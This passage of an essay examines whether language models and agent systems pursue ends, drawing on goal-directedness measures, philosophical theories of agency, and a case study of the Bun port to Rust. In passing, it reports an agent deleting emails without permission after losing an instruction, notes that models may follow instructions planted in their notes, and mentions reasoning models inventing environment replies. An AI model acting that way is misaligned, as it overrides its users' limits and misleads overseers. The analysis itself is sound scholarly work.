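MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares and can see which of them holds cheese. It goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Their method measures how much better one can predict the mouse by assuming that it is after the cheese:

1. Give each outcome a utility U, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
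2. Work out how a mouse that seeks U would behave at each level of competence. To avoid extra assumptions, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility. The mouse then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where β = 0 means random choice and a larger β means greater competence.
3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8 for going to the cheese.
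4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual choices, and subtract the same quantity for a random guess.

The result is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts systematic avoidance as goal-directed. A system that can't affect the outcome scores zero.

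The scores for a series of decisions add up. If every decision has exactly one best option, a thermostat that makes 200 correct choices between on and off scores 200 × ln 2, or 139. A chess program that finds the best of 30 legal moves 40 times scores 40 × ln 30, or 136. The thermostat's higher score doesn't make it more of an agent, because the score measures how much evidence of a goal the behaviour contains, and many simple decisions can provide as much evidence as a few difficult ones.

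Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it, because many different routes do well. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The best possible behaviour scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 17 to 21 when the goal was two to four squares long and so easier to reach.

Applying the measure to a language model requires an outcome outside the model's own text, such as whether a program passes its tests. A system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of producing exactly that output, so scoring a model against its own text would be pointless. A high score on an outside outcome would be evidence for that goal, and a low score would be evidence against it, though the model might still be directed at something nobody thought to measure. The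 method also requires running alternative behaviours in the same environment, which is easy on a small grid but may be infeasible for an agent with access to the internet.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as

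(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model can measure each block any number of times, and averaging nine measurements cuts the typical error to a third.

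Everitt and colleagues worked out how well each model would do if it made full use of its abilities. They gave it the separate task of estimating the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated 10,000 times which two blocks it would pick given those errors. With four blocks, two chosen at random have an average total height of 15 cm, and the best two 17 cm. Suppose the simulated towers average 16.8 cm and the model's actual towers average 16.2 cm (both figures are made up). The model's goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by the simulated gain, which is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67.

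In a second task, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with unknown heights. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

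Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and, given the large uncertainty, may have reached it. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then started building without doing so.

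Longer contexts don't fully explain this. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time within a single context. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But encouragement was far from enough to close the gap.

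The score does not measure agency. A working thermostat would score 1 because it always uses its one ability, while a person who oversleeps would score lower. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its output short, and such a model would measure fewer blocks. A low score could therefore reflect a competing goal rather than a lack of direction.

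All eight models are much less capable than the best models of 2026. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, because these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. We therefore can't tell from the results how fully current agents use their abilities.

### Acting otherwise if the effects were different

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe doesn't meet this definition, because it would be no larger if the pipe were wider. Assuming that the rock wants to stop the water still predicts the result, and the paper uses this example to argue that a definition has to cover what a system would do in different circumstances.

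Their illustration is another mouse, this time on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the cheese is now on the right only 10% of the time, these two numbers swap. A mouse that goes right because of the cheese will start to choose left once it has learned about the change. If it keeps going right, the cheese was not its reason.

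A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. The bacterium also fails, because it keeps swimming towards an attractant that doesn't feed it, though natural selection may change its descendants. The person passes, since a message about a new departure time is enough to change the plan. A chess program passes for changes that reach its search. If a programmer enters a new rule that stalemate wins, the program will start to play for stalemate.

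Kenton and colleagues generally put systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same class as the thermostat, because their policy is frozen after training. A language model's parameters are frozen too, but the model can read in its context that something has changed. Suppose a user tells a coding agent that two commands have swapped their effects. It would be evidence of agency in this sense if the agent reliably switched commands, even for swaps that never occurred in its training text, and evidence against it if the agent kept using the old command.

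A person could be described as following a fixed rule that takes messages as input, so a person is open to the same objection as the agent, whose policy could be defined as the whole function from texts to actions and so wouldn't change when the agent reads the message. MacDermott and colleagues make the related criticism that the definition requires the modeller to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as a decision rule, and others as ordinary events, but doesn't define the difference. The same mouse can then count as an agent in one diagram and not in another.

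### An end represented inside

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that having a belief or desire requires an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. On this view, two systems that behave identically can differ in whether they have goals.

The person has internal states that stand for the end pursued, and so does the chess program, whose memory holds the position and a scoring rule that ranks checkmate above everything else. The thermostat's dial stands for 20 °C in a minimal sense. A bacterium compares the current concentration of sugar with that of a few seconds earlier to detect whether it is moving towards food, but it has no obvious internal state that stands for food it hasn't reached.

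Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from theories of representation. A model's internal states have to carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection, such as training.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained probes, small separate networks that take the model's internal vectors as input. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

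A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. The vectors might contain only a record of the moves, from which the probe itself computes the board. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a test in which researchers edit the vector so that it encodes a white piece instead of a black one, then see whether the model's predicted moves change to match. In Othello-GPT, the representation of the board did affect the predicted moves.

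A board position is not an end, however. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals and plans in the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and a goal square, and chose one step at a time. It made fewer optimal moves as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Rotating or mirroring the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so its success didn't depend on particular layouts.

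When a locked door blocked its way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The hypothesis that the model wants to reach the goal square therefore predicts most of what it does, but a weak tendency to move towards keys explains some of the rest.

Probes of the model's vectors recovered several upcoming moves and a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The vectors contained more of the map and longer plans before the model wrote out its reasoning, and mainly the next move afterwards. The model's actions broadly agreed with this map, so a move that looks like a mistake on the real grid may have made sense on the model's coarse map.

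The prompt contained the goal's position, so finding it inside the model shows only that the model retained it. The upcoming moves were not in the prompt, so they are better evidence of planning, although a probe could in principle compute some of them from the map. As with Othello-GPT, the strongest evidence would come from editing the encoded goal and seeing the agent head somewhere else. If such edits never had an effect, that would count against the claim that the representation guides the model.

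Arghal and colleagues also cite four studies from 2023 to 2025 which found that models select later words before writing the ones in between. To write a rhyming line, for instance, a model could choose the last word first and then write the rest of the line to lead up to it. Such plans are short, but for longer tasks, coding agents often write their plan as a list and then follow it. The end is then represented in the agent system's text as well as in the model's vectors. Researchers can test the written plan in the same way, by changing an item and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

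### An end of one's own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set a much stricter standard. They say an agent must maintain itself as a distinct individual, set its own norms, and initiate its interactions with its surroundings. The bacterium meets this standard. It builds and repairs itself from what it takes in, and dies if it can't, so food is good for it whatever an observer thinks. It also moves by its own activity. The chess program and the thermostat fail the test; a program that loses every game, for example, keeps running just as well as before.

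The person trying to catch a train is an agent on this account too, but catching it has little to do with staying alive. Someone may even pursue an end that shortens their life, such as a hunger strike. A defender of the account therefore has to explain how norms like punctuality or justice arise from self-maintenance.

A language model would come closer to this standard if it were part of a system that acted to preserve itself and whose survival depended on what it did. An example would be an agent that earned the money for its own servers and stopped running when the money ran out. A system is further from the standard if its operators keep it running regardless of what it does.

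van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, wanted a threshold that a machine could reach without being alive or conscious. In their model, three things shape what an agent does: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways in which it can act), and its environment. Its actions change these in turn.

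An agent also has to develop new goals while it pursues those it started with. A capuchin monkey looking for food learns from others to crack things open with a stone. It may then set out to crack open all kinds of objects, including some it has never seen another monkey try. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude single-celled organisms, which regulate themselves but seem to react in ways typical of their kind rather than based on what the individual has learned. They therefore don't count a bacterium as an agent, although it would be one if self-maintenance were the criterion.

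The table compares the accounts. Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat and people, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss people and single-celled organisms. The other entries apply the definitions to cases these papers don't cover.

| | Goals predict it well | Would adapt to different effects | Represents its end | Maintains itself and sets its norms | Forms new goals from its own history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
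| Thermostat | Yes, but a simpler description does as well | No | Barely | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Only if the change reaches its search | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Roughly | No, though its descendants might | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Person with a plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the person passes every test, and no two columns are the same. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a language model and still disagree about whether it pursues ends.

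van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, because people still prescribed what they should do and learn. They were more impressed by the "generative agents" that Park and colleagues had built in 2023. Each of these controlled a character in a simulated town. It started from a paragraph about the character's personality and relationships, stored its experiences, and used them to make plans. Within the simulation, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought, these systems fit the model, although they sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or invented events.

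Goldstein and Levinstein raise a similar doubt about coding agents, which get their goals from a user's prompt and start each session with no memory of earlier sessions. The lack of memory is easier to change, since an agent can save notes in a file and read them in the next session. The origin of the goals isn't decisive either, since employees also get many of their goals from other people, and in van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model every agent starts with goals it didn't choose.

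On this account, the important question is whether an individual's further goals develop from its experience. Breaking a user's task into steps is weak evidence of this, because the steps serve no purpose once the task is done. Stronger evidence would come from giving two copies of the same agent different experiences and then leaving both without instructions. If they adopted different aims and kept them in later sessions, their histories would be shaping their goals. If deleting the saved history didn't change what they did, that would be evidence against such an influence.

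## Whether the limits rule out pursuing ends

A theorem about circuits or a measurement of memory bandwidth doesn't by itself show that a language model can't pursue ends. That conclusion also needs a premise about what pursuing an end requires. Four arguments of this kind are common, each starting from a different feature of the model: its mapping from text to probabilities is fixed, every run starts fresh, its parameters don't change with experience, and it depends on people.

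### A fixed mapping from text to probabilities

The argument from the fixed mapping runs as follows:

1. A language model is a fixed function from text to probabilities for the next token, and sampling from these adds only chance.
2. A system that consists of a fixed function and chance does not act for reasons.
3. Pursuing an end means acting for reasons.
4. So a language model does not pursue ends.

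Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends a similar argument about moral responsibility. He argues that a responsible agent must be able to stand by its actions or disown them. It must therefore regard them as its own and have intrinsic intentionality, which means that its internal states are about something for the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22 °C is about the temperature only for the people who read it, and a wrong reading means that the thermometer is broken, since a thermometer can't make a mistake. Keshet holds that a language model's output is like that reading, so the model can't be responsible for it.

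Models might pursue ends even if they aren't responsible for anything. A dog that digs for a bone pursues an end, though few people would hold it morally responsible. Keshet's claim about intrinsic intentionality matters more here because it would also count against models pursuing ends, if an end has to mean something to the system that pursues it.

Premise 1 is true of the bare model. Keshet is also right that a random draw is not a choice. A chess program that breaks ties at random is no more directed at checkmate than one that doesn't. Premise 2 is weaker, because following a fixed rule doesn't by itself prevent something from acting for reasons. If the brain obeys physical laws, a person's behaviour also depends only on the state of the brain, its inputs and perhaps chance. Keshet himself says that free will depends on responding to reasons and owning one's actions, and that it doesn't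 require indeterminism.

In *Going Whole Hog*, a book that defends the view that ChatGPT has a mind, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call the underlying mistake the "just an X" fallacy. A van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is just pigment. A critic who adds the premise that token prediction explains everything a model does has to show that it explains what looks like understanding and answering questions. Cappelen and Dever say nobody knows how to do that for a model or for a brain.

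In further support of his claim that models don't act for reasons, Keshet says that training teaches a model only the statistical regularities of language and never involves sampling. This describes only the first phase of training. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The score may depend on whether a program passes its tests or a calculation is correct. Such training selects for reaching results, though this doesn't prove that the results mean anything to the model.

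He also relies on Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols can have a meaning of their own if only other symbols define them. Cappelen and Dever reply that people can talk about mountains they have never seen, because other speakers connect their words to the mountains. A model's training text connects it to the world in a similar way. Human thoughts also get their meaning from other speakers. Someone who thinks that quarks come in three colours gets the content of that thought mostly from the language of physicists. Getting meaning from others therefore doesn't distinguish models from people, although a critic can still deny that a model's states mean anything *to the model*.

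Whether a model responds to reasons depends on the function it computes, and experiments can provide evidence about that. In Arghal and colleagues' grid, the model always fetched the key it needed, which is evidence that it responds to reasons, although it sometimes weakened that evidence by also picking up a useless key. Keshet describes another kind of failure, in which a model may state that people ought to keep promises and later write a justification for breaking one, but cannot reconcile the two. Within one run, a model can compare its earlier statement with the new one. If the statements come from separate runs, the objection amounts to saying that nothing lasts from one run to the next.

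### Starting afresh

That objection can be an argument in its own right:

1. Each run starts with only the text that the context manager supplies, and the context window is bounded.
2. To pursue an end, a system has to keep that end for as long as it works towards it.
3. Nothing carries an end from one run to the next.
4. So a language model can't pursue an end beyond a single run.

Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would not rule out pursuing an end within a single run. A person who wants to catch a train needs to keep that end only until the train leaves, and a run with a million-token window can cover a long piece of work.

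Premise 3 is true of the bare model but false of an agent system that saves its instructions in a file. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare such a system to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and so writes down his goals, the steps towards them and the facts he needs. They say these notes restore the agency he lost to amnesia. People with severe amnesia also learn in rehabilitation to run their days from diaries and alarms. If such a person reads about an 8:15 train in her diary and goes to the station, she is trying to catch the train, even though she doesn't remember planning to.

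The comparison has a weakness. Notes do nothing without a reader who is disposed to act on them. The woman with the diary still has her knowledge and character from before her illness, and she wants to keep her appointments. A model's parameters supply part of this, because training has given it a strong tendency to follow instructions in its context. But the model may also follow instructions that somebody else has slipped into its notes. (In the film, other people exploit Leonard in just this way.)

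An end that exists only as text is also easy to lose. Wang and colleagues' agent deleted emails without permission when compaction dropped the instruction to wait. Such failures make the pursuit of an end unreliable, and may be frequent enough to make an agent useless for some tasks. But they don't show that the agent had no end while the text was there, just as forgetting an appointment doesn't show that a person never meant to keep it.

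### What its own activity leaves behind

The argument from frozen parameters concerns the effect of a system's actions on the system:

1. An agent's activity changes the agent.
2. A deployed model's parameters stay the same whatever the model does.
3. So a deployed model is not an agent.

Fixed parameters alone don't rule out pursuing ends. Developers can update a model's parameters during use, and even when they don't, an agent system's files change as it works. A person's genes also stay almost the same throughout life, while experience changes other parts of the person.

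Barandiaran and Almendros make a much stronger case, in which frozen parameters are only one symptom of the problem. They test language models against the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009.

An agent must have **individuality**, meaning that it produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros extend this idea from metabolism to mental life, where a network of habits sustains itself. For example, a philosopher keeps up the habits of a philosopher by writing philosophy. But a language model exists because people built it and keep it running, and its output does nothing to keep it in existence. They add that it is hard to say whether the individual would be the text the model is processing, the operations that transform this text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it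 is processing.

**Normativity.** An agent's standards for what goes well or badly have to come from what it needs in order to continue. The philosopher's identity gives her a reason to get the next sentence right. A model's standards come from a loss function that its developers chose, and the model risks nothing if it fails. Barandiaran and Almendros call its output "purpose-structured" because the model learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, and "purpose-bound" because later training keeps the output within limits that people accept. But they deny that any concern for the result guides the model while it writes.

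**Interactional asymmetry.** An agent has to be the source of what happens between it and its surroundings, even when it serves someone else's needs, as a nurse does. A language model only responds to prompts, but Barandiaran and Almendros consider that it fails this condition only partially. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so a model in an agent system can change the course of its own activity.

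They conclude that a language model is an automaton, a "library-that-talks", and not an agent. They also accept that this depends on the theory, and say that language models easily count as agents on accounts that define the mind by the processing of representations.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They write that a model can find errors in its earlier output only when asked, but models that reason before answering now often reject a false step without being asked. This hardly affects the main argument, because a model that corrects an error in a user's program is still applying the user's standard.

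Continual learning wouldn't answer these objections either. Reinforcement learning during use changes the parameters, but someone outside the model still decides which results to reward. To meet the condition of individuality, the learning would have to help keep the system in existence. So this case against agency would remain almost intact even if the parameters weren't frozen.

### Hardware, energy and instructions from people

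A related argument concerns where everything comes from:

1. People supply a language model's hardware, energy, training objective and instructions.
2. An end is a system's own only if it arises from the system itself.
3. So any end that a language model serves belongs to people and not to the model.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives the fullest version, based on biology. Every organism needs a constant flow of matter and energy from its surroundings, so his argument depends on what the organism does with that supply, not on the fact that it comes from outside. A cell's enzymes help make its proteins and membranes, the membranes and transport proteins maintain the chemical conditions inside the cell, and new enzymes fold into their working shape only under those conditions. Each process depends on the others, so the cell as a whole makes itself, which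 biologists call autopoiesis. The first goal of any organism is therefore to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal.

An algorithm does no work to persist. People can store it, erase it and load it again years later, and it will run exactly as before. Jaeger concludes that it acts only on behalf of a person or organisation, if it acts at all. He thinks software can mimic an agent, sometimes extremely well, without becoming one.

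Jaeger also points out that engineers keep software and hardware as separate as possible, so that one computer can run any program. In a cell the two can't be separated, because genes code for the enzymes that read the genes, whereas a program doesn't build the chip it runs on. He also borrows a distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every possible problem has a precise definition. Organisms live in a large world, where they first have to find out what is relevant to their needs. He holds that algorithms exist only in small worlds, where nothing is hidden from them or matters to them.

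The claim that nothing stays hidden doesn't fit agent systems. A coding agent that has to fix a vaguely described bug sees only a few files at first and must decide which others to open, and the user's description may be misleading. All its input consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but it can't tell from the vocabulary what an unopened file contains. Jaeger could make the better argument that a file is relevant only because the user wants the bug fixed, but that argument depends entirely on where the goal came from.

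Cappelen and Dever deny that a goal's origin determines whose goal it is. Parents instil many interests in their children, and the interests are still the children's own. Cappelen and Dever also argue that if selection over generations can create an aim, selection during training can too. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped their owners to survive and reproduce. Training likewise keeps parameter settings that score well and discards the rest. They add that a model can pick goals. If asked to choose whether to play a chess position to win or to lose, ChatGPT will choose one and play accordingly.

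A defender of Jaeger can answer the first two points. A child has needs, such as food and sleep, that no parent instilled, and later interests can grow out of them or conflict with them. By contrast, developers choose the score used to train a model. The chess example is also weak support, because the user asked for the choice. Cappelen and Dever anticipate this objection and reply that people rarely have a further interest that explains why they have a given one. That is true, but it doesn't show that the model would have chosen anything if nobody had asked.

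### Arguing from a list of lacks

Cappelen and Dever call a common pattern in such arguments the Game of Lacks. Someone claims that a language model can't have some mental feature because it lacks something that feature requires. For example, Butlin and Viebahn argue that a model can't make assertions because nothing is good or bad for it, so nobody can sanction it for making a false one.

One reply is that a model can pursue ends without the thing it lacks. The best evidence would be a person who also lacks it and still pursues ends. People differ enormously in their senses, memories and ways of life, so a proposed condition that some thinking person fails to meet is probably wrong. This reply works well against the argument from fresh starts, because people with amnesia pursue ends.

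Another reply is that the model does have the supposedly missing thing, perhaps in an unfamiliar form. Cappelen and Dever illustrate one version of this reply with a murder case. Suppose there is strong evidence that Smith shot Jones, but somebody objects that the murderer must have owned a gun and Smith didn't. If the evidence that Smith didn't own a gun is weak, it is reasonable to conclude that he did. In the same way, if ChatGPT clearly answers questions, and answering questions requires understanding, one should conclude that ChatGPT understands.

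Cappelen and Dever's argument starts from billions of conversations in which users took ChatGPT to be answering them. But people also readily attributed understanding to ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that mostly turned their own sentences into questions, and Cappelen and Dever agree that ELIZA had no such ability. They say language models are far more flexible and sensitive to detail than ELIZA. In that case, the flexibility is the evidence, and the users' impressions add little to it.

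Theorists of autonomy, such as Jaeger, Barandiaran and Almendros, have an answer to the Game of Lacks. Every living person maintains a body. People with amnesia do, and so do patients on ventilators, whose cells go on producing proteins and repairing tissue. Even during a hunger strike, a person's body works to stay alive. Every undisputed agent is alive, so nobody can point to one that doesn't maintain itself.

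All undisputed agents maintain themselves, but that alone doesn't prove that self-maintenance is necessary for having ends. They are also all made of carbon compounds, and few people think that having ends requires carbon. But theorists of autonomy think the link is no accident, because a living thing stops existing unless it does certain things, so some outcomes are bad for it whatever an observer thinks. Jaeger, following the philosopher Hans Jonas, calls this condition precarious. A model also stops existing if people delete every copy of its file, but the model doesn't have to do anything to preserve the file. A bigger context window, faster chips or continual learning wouldn't change this.

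Precariousness supports the claim that a language model has no ends *of its own*, in the sense that nothing matters to it. It has no bearing on whether a system behaves as if it were directed at an end, or contains a representation of an end that guides what it does. A chess program can win a game without having any stake in it. For the same reason, Jaeger goes too far when he infers from the absence of natural agency that an AI system running out of control is extremely unlikely. Whether a system can cause harm while working towards some result depends on what it can do and what directs it, not on whether the result matters to it.

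### Good pursuit with limited means

Every known agent is finite. A person can keep only a few things in mind at once, thinks with a brain that runs on 20 watts, and eventually dies. If any limit on memory or computation ruled out pursuing ends, people couldn't pursue them either. Two traditions in the study of decisions instead use such limits to work out what counts as pursuing an end *well*.

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon objected to theories in which a rational person knows every option, foresees all consequences and picks the best. Nobody has the information or the time for that. Simon described people as satisficing, meaning they search until they find an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house can't know every future offer, so she may set a price and accept the first offer above it. If no such offer comes, she lowers the price. Simon called this kind of decision-making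 bounded rationality.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave a precise version of the idea for machines in 1995. They asked which program a given machine should run, not which action would be best. If machine M works in environment E, and U is the utility of what happens there, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E, U)

where l ranges over the programs that M can run, and V is the expected utility of running l on M. The time that a program spends thinking counts, because the environment keeps changing in the meantime.

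One of their examples was a mail sorter. Suppose each letter reaches the bins after 10 seconds (the figures here are invented). Program A reads the full address, takes 15 seconds and is right 99% of the time. Program B reads only the postcode, takes 4 seconds and is right 90% of the time. On this machine B is better, because A never finishes in time. On a machine twice as fast, A takes 7.5 seconds and becomes the better program. The end is the same in both cases, but the best way to pursue it depends on the hardware.

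The same holds for a language model. An agent with a small context window does well to copy the user's instructions into a file regularly, although this would waste tokens if its memory were unlimited. A slow model may do better with a short plan it can finish before a deadline than with an excellent one that comes too late. Everitt and colleagues' score is based on similar reasoning, since it compares a model's result with what that model could achieve with its own abilities.

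This is a reply to anyone who infers from a model's limits that it can't have ends at all. Theorists of autonomy can still object, because the utility U in Russell and Subramanian's formula comes from outside the program, so a program can be bounded-optimal for an end that is entirely somebody else's.

### Which thing would be the agent?

Each of the four arguments is about "the model", but their premises are true of different things. The bare model is a mapping that doesn't change with use. A run changes with every token generated, but it ends. An agent system can last for months and rewrite its own files.

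| Candidate | How long it can keep an end | Does its activity change it? | Does it maintain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | General tendencies, as long as the file exists | No | No |
| One run | Until the run stops or the end leaves the window | Yes, through the text it writes | No |
| Agent system | As long as its files and its loop last | Yes, through its files | No, in ordinary use |
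| Agent system with its operators | As long as the people keep at it | Yes | The people do |

Suppose two runs of the same model play chess against each other. The goal of winning as White predicts one run's moves, and the goal of winning as Black predicts the other's. These goals are better attributed to the runs than to the parameters, because an agent with both goals at once would be trying to win as both sides, which predicts nothing. A tendency that appears in every run, such as giving helpful answers, is better attributed to the parameters because training put it there. Cappelen and Dever similarly distinguish a model's deeply entrenched goals from passing ones, such as winning a particular game.

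We can test where an end that outlasts a run is stored by replacing one part of the system and checking whether the end survives. If an operator swaps in a different model halfway through a project, and the new model continues the work after reading the project files, the end was not in the old parameters. The end was in the files if the operator keeps the model but deletes them, and the next run lacks the information to continue. But files can't act, and the model needs something to act on, so the end belongs to the whole system, roughly as a company's plan can outlast any of its employees.

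On the accounts that rely on prediction or representation, an agent system can therefore pursue a long-term end that the model alone can't. Whether the model or the whole system is assessed matters much less on the accounts that rely on autonomy. Adding files and tools gives the system more control over its own activity, which helps it meet the condition of interactional asymmetry, but people still pay for the servers and set the task. If the operators count as part of the system, it has members who maintain themselves, but the ends may then belong only to those operators.

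### The port of Bun

A large software project from 2026 shows these distinctions in practice. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, which Sumner started in 2021 in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved it to Rust, largely with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner, so this isn't an independent test of the model.

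Bun's old code had 535,496 lines, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. If a line averages about ten tokens, that is 5.4 million tokens, more than five times a context window of one million. The change added more than a million lines, or roughly 10 million tokens. Two further runs of the model reviewed each commit (a saved set of changes), and reading the new code twice takes about 20 million more. The project therefore needed at least 35 million tokens, enough to fill 35 such windows, before counting reasoning, error messages or failed attempts.

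No single run could have held all of this. Sumner divided the work among four workflows with 16 copies of Claude each. The 64 copies translated the code in about two days. Each handled an average of 8,400 lines, or about 84,000 tokens, which fits easily into one context window. None of the translated code compiled at first, and the copies spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors.

So many runs kept working towards the same end mostly because of things outside the model. The old code specified what each part of the new code had to do. The compiler produced an up-to-date list of errors whenever a run needed one. The test suite had a million assertions, each checking that some piece of behaviour was correct, and it didn't depend on the programming language, so it applied to the new version too. A run with no memory of the earlier work could find out what was left to do by compiling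 the code and running the tests.

In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Sumner says that for most of the 11 days he monitored the workflows, read their output for problems, and had Claude change the loop when something was wrong. He began the project as an experiment that he didn't expect to work, but after a few days much of the test suite passed, and he decided to merge the new code into Bun. So Sumner changed the project's goal while it was under way.

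Whether anything in the Bun port pursued an end depends on what one counts as the agent. The parameters had no end specific to Bun. A single run had a small one, such as fixing one component or finding faults in somebody else's commit. The agent system as a whole moved steadily towards a working port, and that goal predicts its behaviour well. The system also contained a representation of the goal, in the old code and the tests. It is unclear whether it would have adapted to serious trouble without Sumner, because he was there to change the loop. One could test this by running a similar port with nobody watching and introducing a fault into the loop halfway through. Barandiaran, Almendros and Jaeger would count only the people involved as agents.

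A port is also an unusually favourable case, because few projects start with a complete working version of the result and a million checks. If the task had been to design a new product, much less would have kept the system's end fixed, and more would have depended on Sumner or on the model's own judgement.

Sumner arranged how his copies of Claude worked together, but agents can also organise themselves. METR and Redwood Research reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had coordinated their work over several days through shared messages (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).
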